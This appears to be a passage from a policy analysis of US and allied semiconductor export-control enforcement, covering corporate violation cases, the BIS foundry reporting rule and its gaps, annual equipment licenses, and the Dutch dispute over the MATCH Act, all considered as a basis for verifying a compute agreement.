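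It is not publicly known how investigators learned of the South Korean route. Reuters revealed a criminal investigation in 2023, and its reporters Freifeld and Ward wrote in February 2026 that the Justice Department had closed its inquiry without action. BIS fined the company $252.5 million, which is twice the value of the equipment and the most the law allows. It also required two audits, and it can ban the company from exporting if the company fails to pay or complete the audits. The executives and compliance staff responsible no longer work at the company.

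### Mistakes that companies reported themselves

GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, is the closest comparison to what TSMC would do under a compute agreement. Foundries often send a customer's finished wafers straight to the packaging and test company the customer has chosen. One of GlobalFoundries' Chinese customers chose SJ Semiconductor, a company linked to SMIC. BIS put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List in December 2020.

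GlobalFoundries' software checks the "ship to" party of every order against the list. But for this customer, an employee had entered the customer's own name in that field, and SJ Semiconductor appeared only in the address, so the software didn't flag the orders. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) lists 74 unlicensed shipments between February 2021 and October 2022, containing 5,697 wafers worth $17.1 million.

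A second customer also used SJ Semiconductor for packaging, and an employee had filled in the form correctly for that customer. The software blocked those orders, and GlobalFoundries applied for a license. For more than a year, GlobalFoundries was therefore seeking a license to ship the second customer's wafers to SJ Semiconductor, or shipping them under one, while shipping the first customer's wafers there without a license. GlobalFoundries recorded every wafer, so a treaty body that received only totals would have seen nothing unusual and would have needed the delivery addresses to notice the problem.

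GlobalFoundries reported the shipments in April 2023, about 26 months after the first and five months after the last. BIS (2024) fined the company $500,000, or 3 percent of the value of the wafers, and said it had reduced the fine because GlobalFoundries disclosed the shipments itself and cooperated.

Bosch, the German engineering company, took longer to notice its violations. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold Huawei $72 million of sensors and automotive software without licenses. The sensors, which measure things like motion and pressure, are far less of a security concern than AI chips, but they fell under the foreign direct product rule because of the equipment used to make them.

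According to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), the trouble began when a compliance employee in Germany emailed the sensor business that it needed no license if its products contained less than 25 percent US content and none of certain controlled types. The advice confused the foreign direct product rule with the de minimis test. Bosch's American export control team, which might have corrected the mistake, consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on export controls only part-time.

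Several of Bosch's suppliers understood the Huawei rule better than Bosch did. In September 2020, a packaging and test company warned Bosch's sensor business in writing that products the supplier had worked on might be off limits to Huawei. Bosch replied with a general assurance. The supplier pointed out that this did not address the Huawei rule, and Bosch did not pursue the matter.

In February 2021 the maker of some of Bosch's production machines asked for a certificate that the machines would not be used to make Huawei's parts. Staff at the plant signed it, relying on the mistaken email. Between 2021 and 2024 employees signed several more certificates for contract chipmakers. They later said they had not realized Huawei belonged to the category of companies named on the form.

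In June 2023 a prospective supplier told Bosch that none of its products could go to Huawei without authorization, and mentioned Seagate's $300 million penalty. The head of Bosch's sensor business concluded that this made the supplier unsuitable.

These suppliers acted as private monitors, and they were right about the law. But they warned the customer, and nothing in BIS's account suggests that any of them told the US government. They may not have known that Bosch was still selling to Huawei. An agreement relying on certificates between companies would have the same weakness, because a certificate records only what the signer believes or is willing to sign. The supplier that insisted in 2023 also appears to have lost the contract.

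Bosch disclosed the sales to the US authorities before it had finished its own investigation. The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute, citing the disclosure, the company's cooperation and the 66 people it had added to its compliance staff. Bosch was the first company to avoid prosecution under a new department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. It paid $36 million in all, half the value of the sales and about three times its pre-tax profit on them.

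Exyte, a German company that builds chip plants, reported a smaller violation. Its Chinese subsidiary arranged for local distributors to deliver flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar parts worth $2.85 million to an SMIC company in Beijing. The subsidiary knew who the customer was but did not realize American rules could apply to a sale inside China, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*. Exyte paid a $1.5 million penalty, about a quarter of the maximum. Reporting the violation probably also helped it avoid a ban on exports, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026).

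These settlements make it hard for a company deciding whether to report its own violation to predict the penalty. GlobalFoundries and Exyte both reported honest mistakes involving companies tied to SMIC, yet one paid 3 percent of the value of the goods and the other 53 percent. Seagate, which kept selling openly, paid a smaller share of the value of its goods than Bosch did. Timing may explain some of the variation, since GlobalFoundries settled in November 2024, a few months before Lutnick promised a dramatic increase in fines.

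### Who found each problem

The table brings the cases together. The last column gives the penalty as a share of the value of the sales.

| Case | Who found it | Did the company report it? | How long it took | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC: dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B | TechInsights | Yes, in the month of the teardown | 10 to 21 months after the first orders | None announced |
| SK Hynix: memory in a Huawei phone | TechInsights | It opened an inquiry; any report to BIS is unclear | Unknown | None announced |
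| SK Hynix: HBM in Huawei's Ascend 910C | TechInsights | Unclear | Unknown | None announced |
| ASML: DUV sales in 2023 | US officials objected | Denies breaking any agreement | No violation established | None |
| ASML: suspected EUV machine or parts in China | US officials suspect it | Denies it | No violation established | None |
| Seagate: hard drives for Huawei | Seagate announced the sales | Not as a violation | Public within weeks; penalty after 31 months | About 27% |
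| Applied Materials: implanters for SMIC | Not public | No sign that it did | Investigation public in November 2023, about 32 months after the first shipment | 200% |
| Bosch: sensors and software for Huawei | Bosch | Yes | About four years until sales stopped; date of report not public | 50% |
| GlobalFoundries: wafers sent to SJ Semiconductor | GlobalFoundries | Yes | 26 months after the first shipment | 3% |
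| Exyte: parts for SMIC | Exyte | Yes | Date of report not public | 53% |

When Bosch, GlobalFoundries and Exyte found their own violations, the restricted company's name was already in their files. Huawei was on Bosch's invoices, and SJ Semiconductor was in GlobalFoundries' address field. Someone only had to notice the name and understand the rule. TSMC's files would have contained Sophgo's name, but checking it against the Entity List would not have helped, because Sophgo was not on the list until January 2025. It took someone with a finished Huawei processor to connect Sophgo to Huawei.

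A compute agreement would need both audits of company records and teardowns of finished products. Audits could catch mistakes like GlobalFoundries', probably much sooner than 26 months. To catch a front company, a treaty body would have to buy or seize products and take them apart, as TechInsights did. A single processor showed that TSMC's dies had reached Huawei, but investigators needed TSMC's records to find out how many.

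The delays would matter more under an agreement than they do for export controls. BIS can punish a sale three years later and still discourage the next one. But a developer can train a leading AI model in months, so if a foundry discovered after two years that its chips had gone to a forbidden buyer, the buyer might already have done what the agreement was meant to prevent.

### What the public cases leave out

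The table can't reveal how often companies break the rules, because a violation that nobody notices never gets into it. There is a standard way to estimate the missing cases when two independent searches cover the same ground. If one search finds n₁ cases, the other finds n₂, and m cases turn up in both, the total is roughly:

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

In the table, companies found three cases by themselves and TechInsights found three others. Because no case was found by both, m is zero and the formula gives no upper limit. Ten published cases are too few for a serious estimate, and the searches are not independent, since a laboratory has less reason to look for a violation that a company has already admitted. But the lack of overlap suggests that each search misses most of what the other finds, and that both miss some violations.

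The violations most likely to go undetected are sales through a front company of chips that no outsider can later examine. TechInsights could obtain Huawei's phones and processors because Huawei sells them, but it would have a much harder time obtaining an accelerator inside a closed military data center. In July 2026, a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) quoted a press report that a gap in the rules for foundries might be letting an "unknown number" of advanced chips reach Beijing.

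The public cases also leave out some honest behavior. Few voluntarily disclosed violations end in a penalty, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. BIS usually publishes a company's name and conduct only when it imposes a penalty, so companies may report their own violations far more often than the three examples here suggest. To help fill this gap, BIS could publish yearly totals of disclosures and how long each company took to discover the problem, without naming the companies.

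SK Hynix's record looks cleaner than TSMC's, but this may be more because diverted memory is harder to trace than because SK Hynix complied better. An accelerator die has one designer and one foundry, so a diverted die can be traced directly to a customer. Memory is a standard product that may change hands several times. SMIC and CXMT have no comparable record because the controls are meant to limit what they can obtain.

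No published case involves a company that lied about how many chips it had made. This is only weak evidence of honesty, because export controls rarely require companies to report the number. The controls have tested whether companies will refuse a customer, and Applied Materials and Seagate both found reasons not to. BIS has had little chance to learn whether a foundry would report a good customer's chip count honestly when only that customer could contradict it.

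## The reports and licenses the US government already requires

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 after the Sophgo case, comes closest to such a count. Foundries must now tell the US government every quarter how many advanced chips they sold to some customers. TSMC and Samsung have to comply even though neither is American, because their fabs use American tools. Negotiators of a compute agreement could copy this working procedure, but the rule leaves out most of the chips they would want to count.

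### How the rule treats an advanced chip

Entry 3A090.a of the US control list covers the most powerful AI chips, which it defines by their computing performance. Foundries used to be able to rely heavily on what customers said about that performance. BIS now presumes that a logic chip (one that processes data instead of storing it) belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers if it is made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, or if its transistors are not flat. Foundries have to start from that presumption.

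Since this takes in the processors of most new phones, BIS gave foundries and packaging companies some ways to overcome the presumption. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), a law firm's summary, counts three. In the version of January 2025 they were:

- The chip's designer is approved or authorized. US agencies have vetted the approved designers, and BIS publishes their names. Authorized designers are not on the list, but they meet set criteria and supply information for the foundry's quarterly report.
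- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging and test companies packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for chips shipped in 2027 and to 40 billion for those shipped in 2029 or later. A chip that fits none of these cases counts as a controlled AI chip, even if it is meant for a television.

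Overcoming the presumption allows the foundry to rely on the designer's own performance figures, but a chip is still controlled if those figures put it over the limit. Nvidia's leading accelerators, for example, are controlled even though Nvidia is an approved designer.

An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country that US rules treat as a reliable partner in export control. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can be neither approved nor authorized. BIS explained that such companies risk "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. An agreement that included China would instead need Chinese companies to report figures that the other members were prepared to believe, or at least to check.

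### Why BIS counts transistors

BIS wants to control chip performance, which depends on how the designer arranges the transistors as well as how many there are. Because a foundry often can't check performance, BIS looked for features that companies could verify. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

Nobody has to count actual transistors. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter, and adds up the dies in the package:

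T = ρ₁A₁ + ρ₂A₂ + …

Here ρ is the transistor density of the process and A is the area of the die. A 16-nanometer process fits roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a die would need 1,000 square millimeters to hold 30 billion, but today's lithography machines can't print a die larger than 858 square millimeters. A 7-nanometer process, with a density of about 90 million, needs only 333 square millimeters, and a 5-nanometer process, with about 140 million, needs 214. The limit therefore applies mostly to large dies made with 7-nanometer or newer processes, and to packages that join several smaller dies.

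The formula usually gives too high a number, because real designs don't pack transistors as tightly as the process allows. Nvidia's H100, made with a 5-nanometer-class process, has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimeters, but the formula gives about 114 billion. For an agency trying to catch disguised AI chips, an overestimate is better than an underestimate. A treaty body could use the same test to decide which products to ask about, but it would need real performance figures to add up a country's computing power.

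The limit of 30 billion transistors replaced a looser guideline from 2023, in which BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limit, and foundries had no guidance on those orders.

Lowering the limit made evasion harder but did not end it. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes a method that BIS has since tried to block. A Chinese-funded company sets up a front company in Southeast Asia, divides its AI design into pieces that each stay under the limit, and orders them from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan, so every transistor count could be correct.

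### An order from a Taiwanese designer

Suppose a Taiwanese company that is not on the approved list designs an accelerator with HBM and a single 600-square-millimeter die. It orders 2,000 wafers from TSMC on a 5-nanometer process. The approximation used earlier gives 90 whole dies per wafer, so the order comes to 180,000 dies. At a 70 percent yield, 126,000 of them work.

TSMC knows at once that the presumption applies, because 5 nanometers is below the 16/14-nanometer threshold. The formula gives 84 billion transistors for each die, so neither TSMC nor a packaging company could attest that the package has fewer than 30 billion. TSMC has to check the designer instead, which is headquartered in Taiwan and has no Chinese parent. If the designer also agrees to supply the information for TSMC's report, it counts as an authorized designer, and TSMC can accept its performance figures.

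The "Know Your Customer" vetting form comes next. It covers whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether the designer or anyone else in the deal appears on the US government's combined list of restricted parties, and general warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a party that seems to be paying too much. A "yes" that TSMC can't explain is a red flag that it must investigate before going ahead.

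Suppose the designer lists a freight company's warehouse as the final destination. TSMC asks why and learns that the warehouse holds wafers for a nearby packaging plant. TSMC can then ship the wafers. A delivery within Taiwan needs no license, but the accelerator is powerful enough to remain on the control list, so later sales to some countries will require one.

If TSMC sells the chips in September 2026, they belong in its report for August through October, which is due at the end of November. BIS's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”* (2025), the text of section 743.9 of the export regulations, sets out what the report must contain:

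- the designer's name, address and contact person;
- the completed vetting form;
- for each type of controlled chip, the designer, the product name and the model number if TSMC knows it;
- the quantity sold to the designer during the quarter.

TSMC can send all this by email. The report does not have to give the number of wafers, the yield or the amount of memory that will go with the dies, so a treaty body could not use it alone to run the comparison with SK Hynix's and Samsung's deliveries. Section 743.9 also does not specify whether "quantity" includes dies that failed their tests. If TSMC sells whole wafers, it might report 180,000 chips with the failed dies or 126,000 without them. The difference of 54,000 accelerators would matter to a treaty body, but it hardly matters to BIS, because either number shows that an unfamiliar company is buying a lot of AI chips.

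The starting date of the first report is uncertain because Section 743.9 gives January 15, 2025, while the explanation BIS published with the rule gives January 31. Anyone totaling figures from the reports would need to know which date each foundry used.

The reports also arrive late. A chip that TSMC sells on the first day of a quarter is reported about four months later, and one sold on the last day about one month later. This delay is much shorter than the 26 months GlobalFoundries took to disclose its shipments, but still long compared with a training run of a few months.

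### The chips that no foundry has to report

If the same 2,000 wafers had been for Nvidia, TSMC would have reported nothing. Section 743.9 requires reports only on chips made for authorized designers, and it exempts designers that BIS has moved to the approved list.

That list began with 33 companies. They include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras, as well as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which design AI chips for their own data centers. Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block are also on the list. Since Nvidia alone designs the vast majority of AI chips, the reports must miss nearly all of the accelerators that TSMC makes.

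The exemption makes sense for export control. BIS wanted better reporting on newer customers, who it thought were more likely to pass chips to a forbidden buyer. It looked at each approved designer's ownership, compliance history, and ability to prevent diversion. If BIS trusts Nvidia to describe its own chips correctly, a quarterly list of Nvidia's orders would do little to expose a front company. Monitors of a compute agreement, however, would need to know how many chips the trusted companies have.

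Besides the largest customers, the reports also omit Chinese designers, the customers that worried Washington most. Chinese designers are left out for a different reason: they can't be authorized, so section 743.9 does not cover them. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could still get an advanced chip from TSMC if the foundry or an approved packaging company attested that the chip's transistor count was low enough, but the rule did not require TSMC to include that order in its quarterly report.

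| Designer | What the foundry needed before November 19, 2026 | What it needs now | In the quarterly report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Nvidia | The designer's own performance figures | The same | No |
| Authorized, such as the Taiwanese company above | The designer's figures and a vetting form | The same | Yes |
| Headquartered in China | A low transistor count, or a license | A license, unless an exception applies | No |
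| Headquartered in Singapore or Malaysia | A low transistor count, or a license where the rules required one | BIS approval of the designer, or a license | No |

The way BIS wrote the rule leaves two more gaps. The rule covers only logic chips, so SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron don't have to report their HBM. It also covers only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so a foundry that makes a chip in Arizona and sells it to a customer in the United States doesn't have to report the sale. A report meant to satisfy China could hardly leave out such chips.

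The reports will also shrink with time. Authorized status is temporary, meant for companies on their way to the approved list. After December 31, 2026, a designer keeps that status for only 180 days after it applies for approval. If BIS approves the designer, the foundry stops reporting its chips; otherwise, the foundry can't rely on the designer's figures and has to use a transistor count or treat the chips as controlled. For a designer that applies on the last day of 2026, the 180 days end on June 29, 2027, and after that the quarterly reports may contain little except the orders of recent applicants.

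The US government could close much of the gap without creating a new system. The foundries already keep the records, and BIS says it may impose reporting requirements on approved designers if they raise security or foreign policy concerns. BIS could also amend section 743.9 so that foundries report every chip above the performance limit, whoever designed it. When it put the reporting duty on foundries, BIS argued that only a few companies can make these chips, so they can report on a much larger number of designers and packaging companies at little cost. That argument also applies to orders from large designers such as Nvidia.

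### Eighteen months of doubt

For much of 2025 and 2026, it was unclear how far the Foundry Due Diligence Rule still applied. BIS had written it to work with the AI Diffusion Rule, another January 2025 regulation, which would have required a license to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule determined which chips foundries had to treat as advanced AI chips, and the AI Diffusion Rule determined where those chips needed a license. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally repeal it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that the status of some of that rule's elements remained unclear from then on.

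It would have been risky for a foundry to stop presuming that a chip was controlled, though it could reasonably question the presumption if the license requirement behind it was not being enforced. Older rules required the licenses for China, and BIS had never said that it was dropping the reports. A foundry that supplied authorized designers throughout should have filed seven reports by early December 2026.

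BIS showed in April 2026 that it still considered the rule active by extending the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approval. On April 7, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline from April 13 to December 31. BIS said that companies needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to result in 75 more applications, which are submitted as requests for BIS's opinion, and 20 more approved designers.

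Adding those 20 designers to the list would benefit the companies, but each addition removes another customer from the quarterly reports. The extension let unlisted designers stay authorized for the rest of the year without applying, so the reports continued longer than BIS had planned.

Members of Congress kept pressing the issue over the summer. Moolenaar wrote to BIS in August about the Sophgo orders. The rule was by then a year and a half old, and Chinese designers could still order advanced chips on the basis of a transistor count.

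### Objections to the rule

In their comments on the controls of 2022 and later, many chip companies asked for more detailed guidance on how to tell whether a chip exceeded the limits. BIS presented the process and transistor tests as its answer. A clear test protects honest foundries because they no longer have to guess the purpose of designs they can't interpret.

In *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chipmakers, still had comments and questions about particular foundry provisions. The presumption is broad enough to cover many products that have nothing to do with AI, and their makers have to prove that they don't. BIS had already said that most designers could keep ordering without a license, because foundries earn the vast majority of their revenue from countries whose designers can be authorized.

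BIS is probably right that the burden on foundries is small. A form and a sales figure for each customer are not much work for a company that manages thousands of products. Small designers have more reason to complain, because they have to disclose information about their business to a supplier and then wait for US agencies to approve them. If BIS takes longer than 180 days to decide, a designer could lose its authorized status without having done anything wrong. BIS needed more processing time in April, which suggests that this was a real possibility.

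According to 이, mainly smaller designers without approved status relied on the transistor attestations. Nvidia and Apple never needed them. BIS then tightened the attestations, which was bound to hurt small companies first, along with the foundries and packaging companies that serve them. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean.

### The changes of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect three days later. It mainly covers overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also changed what foundries must do.

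Under the new rule, a low transistor count no longer overcomes the presumption if the designer is in China, Russia or another country of concern to the United States, or has its ultimate parent there. BIS applied the same restriction to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. A designer from Singapore can still apply for approval, but one from China can't, so a foundry has to treat the Chinese designer's advanced chips as controlled. BIS said this gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use chip production in third countries.

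BIS also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, ending the doubt about it. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept one important part, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the US still has a legal basis for requiring a count of all such chips.

The November rule also requires some new reports. Shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license. BIS waives the license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but then the company that ships the chips must report the transaction. If Nvidia's chips go to an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia, BIS should receive a report, even though TSMC never had to report making the chips.

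For data centers, the new license requirement starts when Chinese companies get access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," BIS's measure for AI chips, which equals about 760 Nvidia H100s. A chip exporter has to ask who owns its customer and who will use the computing power. These questions concern what happens after delivery, where TSMC's records are weakest. But exporters gather this information only where a Chinese user or a risky destination is involved, and an agreement would need it for every large data center.

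### What TSMC and Samsung stopped shipping

Both foundries reacted within days. TSMC told staff to halt affected orders on processes of 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtained a US license, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the matter. Chinese designers would generally be limited to 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations and did not comment on market rumors.

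Another source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If the source is right, TSMC was making advanced chips for Chinese AI companies two years after the Sophgo case, presumably because each design passed the tests in force at the time. None of those chips would have appeared in the quarterly reports.

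Samsung also stopped some shipments. In *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) relays a Financial Times report that named two of Samsung's Chinese customers, TikTok's owner ByteDance and Kunlun, the AI chip business of the search company Baidu. The halt covered only part of what Samsung made for them, and its size was unconfirmed.

The halts also affected phone chips. A processor of 110 square millimeters, made on a process that fits 200 million transistors into each square millimeter, has 22 billion transistors, so it would have passed the old test. Now a Chinese phone company needs a license for it. Someone in the industry told the Financial Times that the US government would probably grant such licenses, but waiting for them could seriously disrupt production.

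The most useful change for monitoring may be in what TSMC asks its customers. Its new guidance calls for closer checks on where a customer operates, who its parent and main shareholders are, which company will package the chips and how they will travel. The checks also cover orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. If TSMC had asked all this about Sophgo, it might have found the connection to Huawei before TechInsights did, though a well-prepared front company would have had answers ready.

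An order for an advanced chip from a Chinese designer now requires a license application to BIS stating what the chip is, how many the customer wants and who will receive them. The US government will therefore learn more about each order that goes ahead, but there will be fewer orders. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could still change it.

### Annual licenses for plants in China

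The quarterly reports don't cover memory, but the United States can also learn about SK Hynix and Samsung through export controls. Both companies run large memory plants in China, and TSMC has a foundry in Nanjing. These plants use American equipment and need a steady supply of spare parts, much of which falls under those controls.

Until the end of 2025, the three companies had open-ended permission to receive approved kinds of equipment. BIS had made their plants "validated end-users," so suppliers didn't have to apply for a license each time. In late summer 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw this status on December 31. It said it intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing plants, but not to let them expand capacity or upgrade the technology. BIS estimated that the withdrawal would add about 1,000 license applications a year.

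Licensing every pump and valve separately could have stopped production lines. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that US officials had instead proposed yearly approvals to the South Koreans. Samsung and SK Hynix would request a year's supply of restricted equipment, parts and materials in advance and specify the exact quantities. Reuters reported at the end of December that the US government had given both companies annual approval for 2026. TSMC then announced that its Nanjing plant also had an annual license, so its suppliers would not need individual licenses.

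The licenses are not public, so outsiders can't see how detailed the final lists were. But under the plan Bloomberg described, SK Hynix would have to tell a foreign government in advance which machines and parts it meant to bring into its Chinese plants. A company normally keeps such plans from its competitors because they reveal where it expects to increase production and which manufacturing steps cause it trouble.

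An equipment plan would help a treaty body check what goes into a plant, rather than what it sells. If SK Hynix declared ten new etching machines and the toolmakers' records showed twelve deliveries, an inspector would know to look for the other two. Unusual orders for spare parts could also suggest that a plant was running harder than its owner admitted. But the same machines can produce memory for phones or for accelerators, so a plan could not replace a count of HBM stacks. These licenses also don't apply in South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung make many of those stacks.

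The companies also have reason to request more than they need. They can't predict in December which parts will break in August, and a plant that runs out may have to wait for another approval. A sensible manager would therefore add a margin to every item on the list. BIS would then learn the most a plant might need, and would have to compare the list with actual deliveries to find out what the plant used.

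Because the approvals were for 2026, the three companies need new ones for 2027. The first round became public only in the last days of December 2025 and on January 1, so the companies may again learn very late whether their suppliers can keep shipping. BIS could also attach conditions to each renewal. For example, it could ask SK Hynix and Samsung to report their worldwide HBM sales in return for another year's approval, which would give the US government the memory figures that section 743.9 leaves out.

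## What the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments can ask for

SK Hynix and Samsung give Washington their equipment plans because their plants in China need American parts. The South Korean government has ordinary legal authority over both companies because they have their headquarters there. The Dutch government has the same authority over ASML, and Taiwan's government has it over TSMC. All three governments run export controls, and a company that applies for a license has to name its customer and explain what the customer will do with the goods. These applications contain a lot of information about sales to doubtful buyers but much less about sales to trusted ones, and they don't cover goods that stay in the country.

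### Dutch licenses for lithography machines

The Netherlands applies the EU Dual-Use Regulation, which controls civilian goods that also have military uses. Sjoerdsma (2026), the Dutch foreign trade minister, told parliament in June that this regulation is the country's leading legal framework. He wrote that, as a result, Dutch policy does not single out countries, officials judge each application on its merits, and an export control is not an export ban.

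To get an individual license, ASML has to identify the machine, the buyer and the final user, and usually has to include a signed statement from the user about what the machine is for. Dutch officials therefore know which fab will receive the machine, but neither they nor ASML know how many AI chips the fab will make with it.

ASML can ship some machines without an individual license. Machines for Intel's fab in Ireland stay inside the EU, and those for the United States can generally ship under a standing EU authorization for trusted destinations. That authorization does not cover Taiwan or South Korea, so the Dutch government probably has better license files on TSMC's machines than on Intel's.

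Record-keeping rules fill part of this gap. Exporters must record the goods, the quantity, the recipient and, if known, the end user. They must keep these records for at least five years and produce them on request. EU countries must also let their authorities gather information on any order or transaction involving dual-use goods, and can let them enter the premises of the companies involved.

With these powers, the Dutch government could probably obtain most of ASML's list of EUV machines, but it could request the list only to enforce export controls. Dutch administrative law limits inspectors to the information they reasonably need for their task, and no Dutch inspector yet has the task of tracking the world's computing power.

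The Dutch government has more power in an emergency. In the fall of 2025 the economy minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, that gave him power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. He suspended the order about seven weeks later. The government can evidently intervene in a chip company even when no export license is at stake. But the law is meant to keep essential goods available in a crisis, so it would be a weak basis for requiring routine reports to a treaty body.

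### The dispute over the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, the US bill that would restrict ASML's servicing in China, could also take some of these licensing decisions away from the Dutch government. Lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill (in full, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) in April 2026. *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a written exchange between a Dutch member of parliament and the minister, sets out what the House and Senate versions had in common that spring. Under both versions, the US government would ask allies to stop judging sales of critical chipmaking equipment one by one, and instead to control sales to all of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other "countries of concern" and refuse them by default. Maintenance of advanced machines, including those customers already own, could need a license on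 the same terms.

ASML would lose the most on immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by sending the light through a film of water. The bill would ban their export (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). It gives allies 150 days to match the American restrictions. If they don't, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to the allies' equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If the president signed the bill on December 20, 2026, and the 150 days began that day, the allies would have until May 19, 2027.

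The MATCH Act would fall back on the foreign direct product rule, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). BIS already claims authority over ASML's machines under that rule but exempts shipments from the Netherlands. The bill would therefore mainly end an exemption rather than create a new power, which may be why the Dutch government takes the threat so seriously.

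Washington's main argument is military. *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*, a Reuters report from June (Sterling and Alper), describes a fear that China could use advanced chips and chipmaking tools to strengthen its armed forces. The bill would make it harder for Chinese companies to produce AI chips. It also targets gaps in allied controls that Beijing has exploited, according to *ASML stock tumbles as US bill threatens China chip tool sales* (Kumar, 2026).

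American toolmakers have their own interest in closing those gaps. When US law stops one of them from selling to SMIC, a Dutch or Japanese competitor may get the order, as the manager at Applied Materials feared in 2020. The bill gained support in November 2026 after press reports about suspected Chinese spying linked to Nvidia, though ASML does not appear to be involved.

The ban on maintenance would probably slow Chinese chip production more than the ban on sales. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's engineers, however, yields in Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Since more than 300 ASML systems operate in China, the bill's supporters have a strong case that the bill would slow Chinese production. It would also cost ASML a good part of its Chinese market, which made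 up a third of its revenue in 2025.

The Dutch government says it shares the concern about uncontrolled exports, but it wants to decide on them itself. In June, after meeting American officials in Washington, Sjoerdsma argued that export control works best when countries cooperate "out of conviction," according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). He was blunter on November 26, when he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far," according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*. He warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. The cabinet was trying to stop the US bill while preparing for it to pass.

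Four days later Sjoerdsma raised the matter at a meeting of EU trade ministers in Brussels. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed him, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that the EU's own controls had no leakage. The claim about leakage is hard to verify. Some older DUV machines in China have been getting upgrades through the grey market, though the parts may have come from outside the EU.

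The ministers also discussed what to do if the bill became law. Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma would not name any measures but called a joint European response very important. *美国想限制阿斯麦对华出口，欧盟不干了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that his colleagues agreed with the idea of a joint response but saw no need to choose the means yet. The French trade minister had said a week earlier that every EU trade tool was available, though France would not act on impulse. A Polish deputy minister asked both sides to coordinate instead of threatening each other.

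The EU has at least two tools that might apply. Its 1996 Blocking Statute forbids European companies from complying with listed foreign laws, so far mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The EU would have to add the MATCH Act to that list. The 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument allows tariffs and other trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to force a policy on the EU or one of its members. A 150-day ultimatum looks like a fairly clear case of such pressure.

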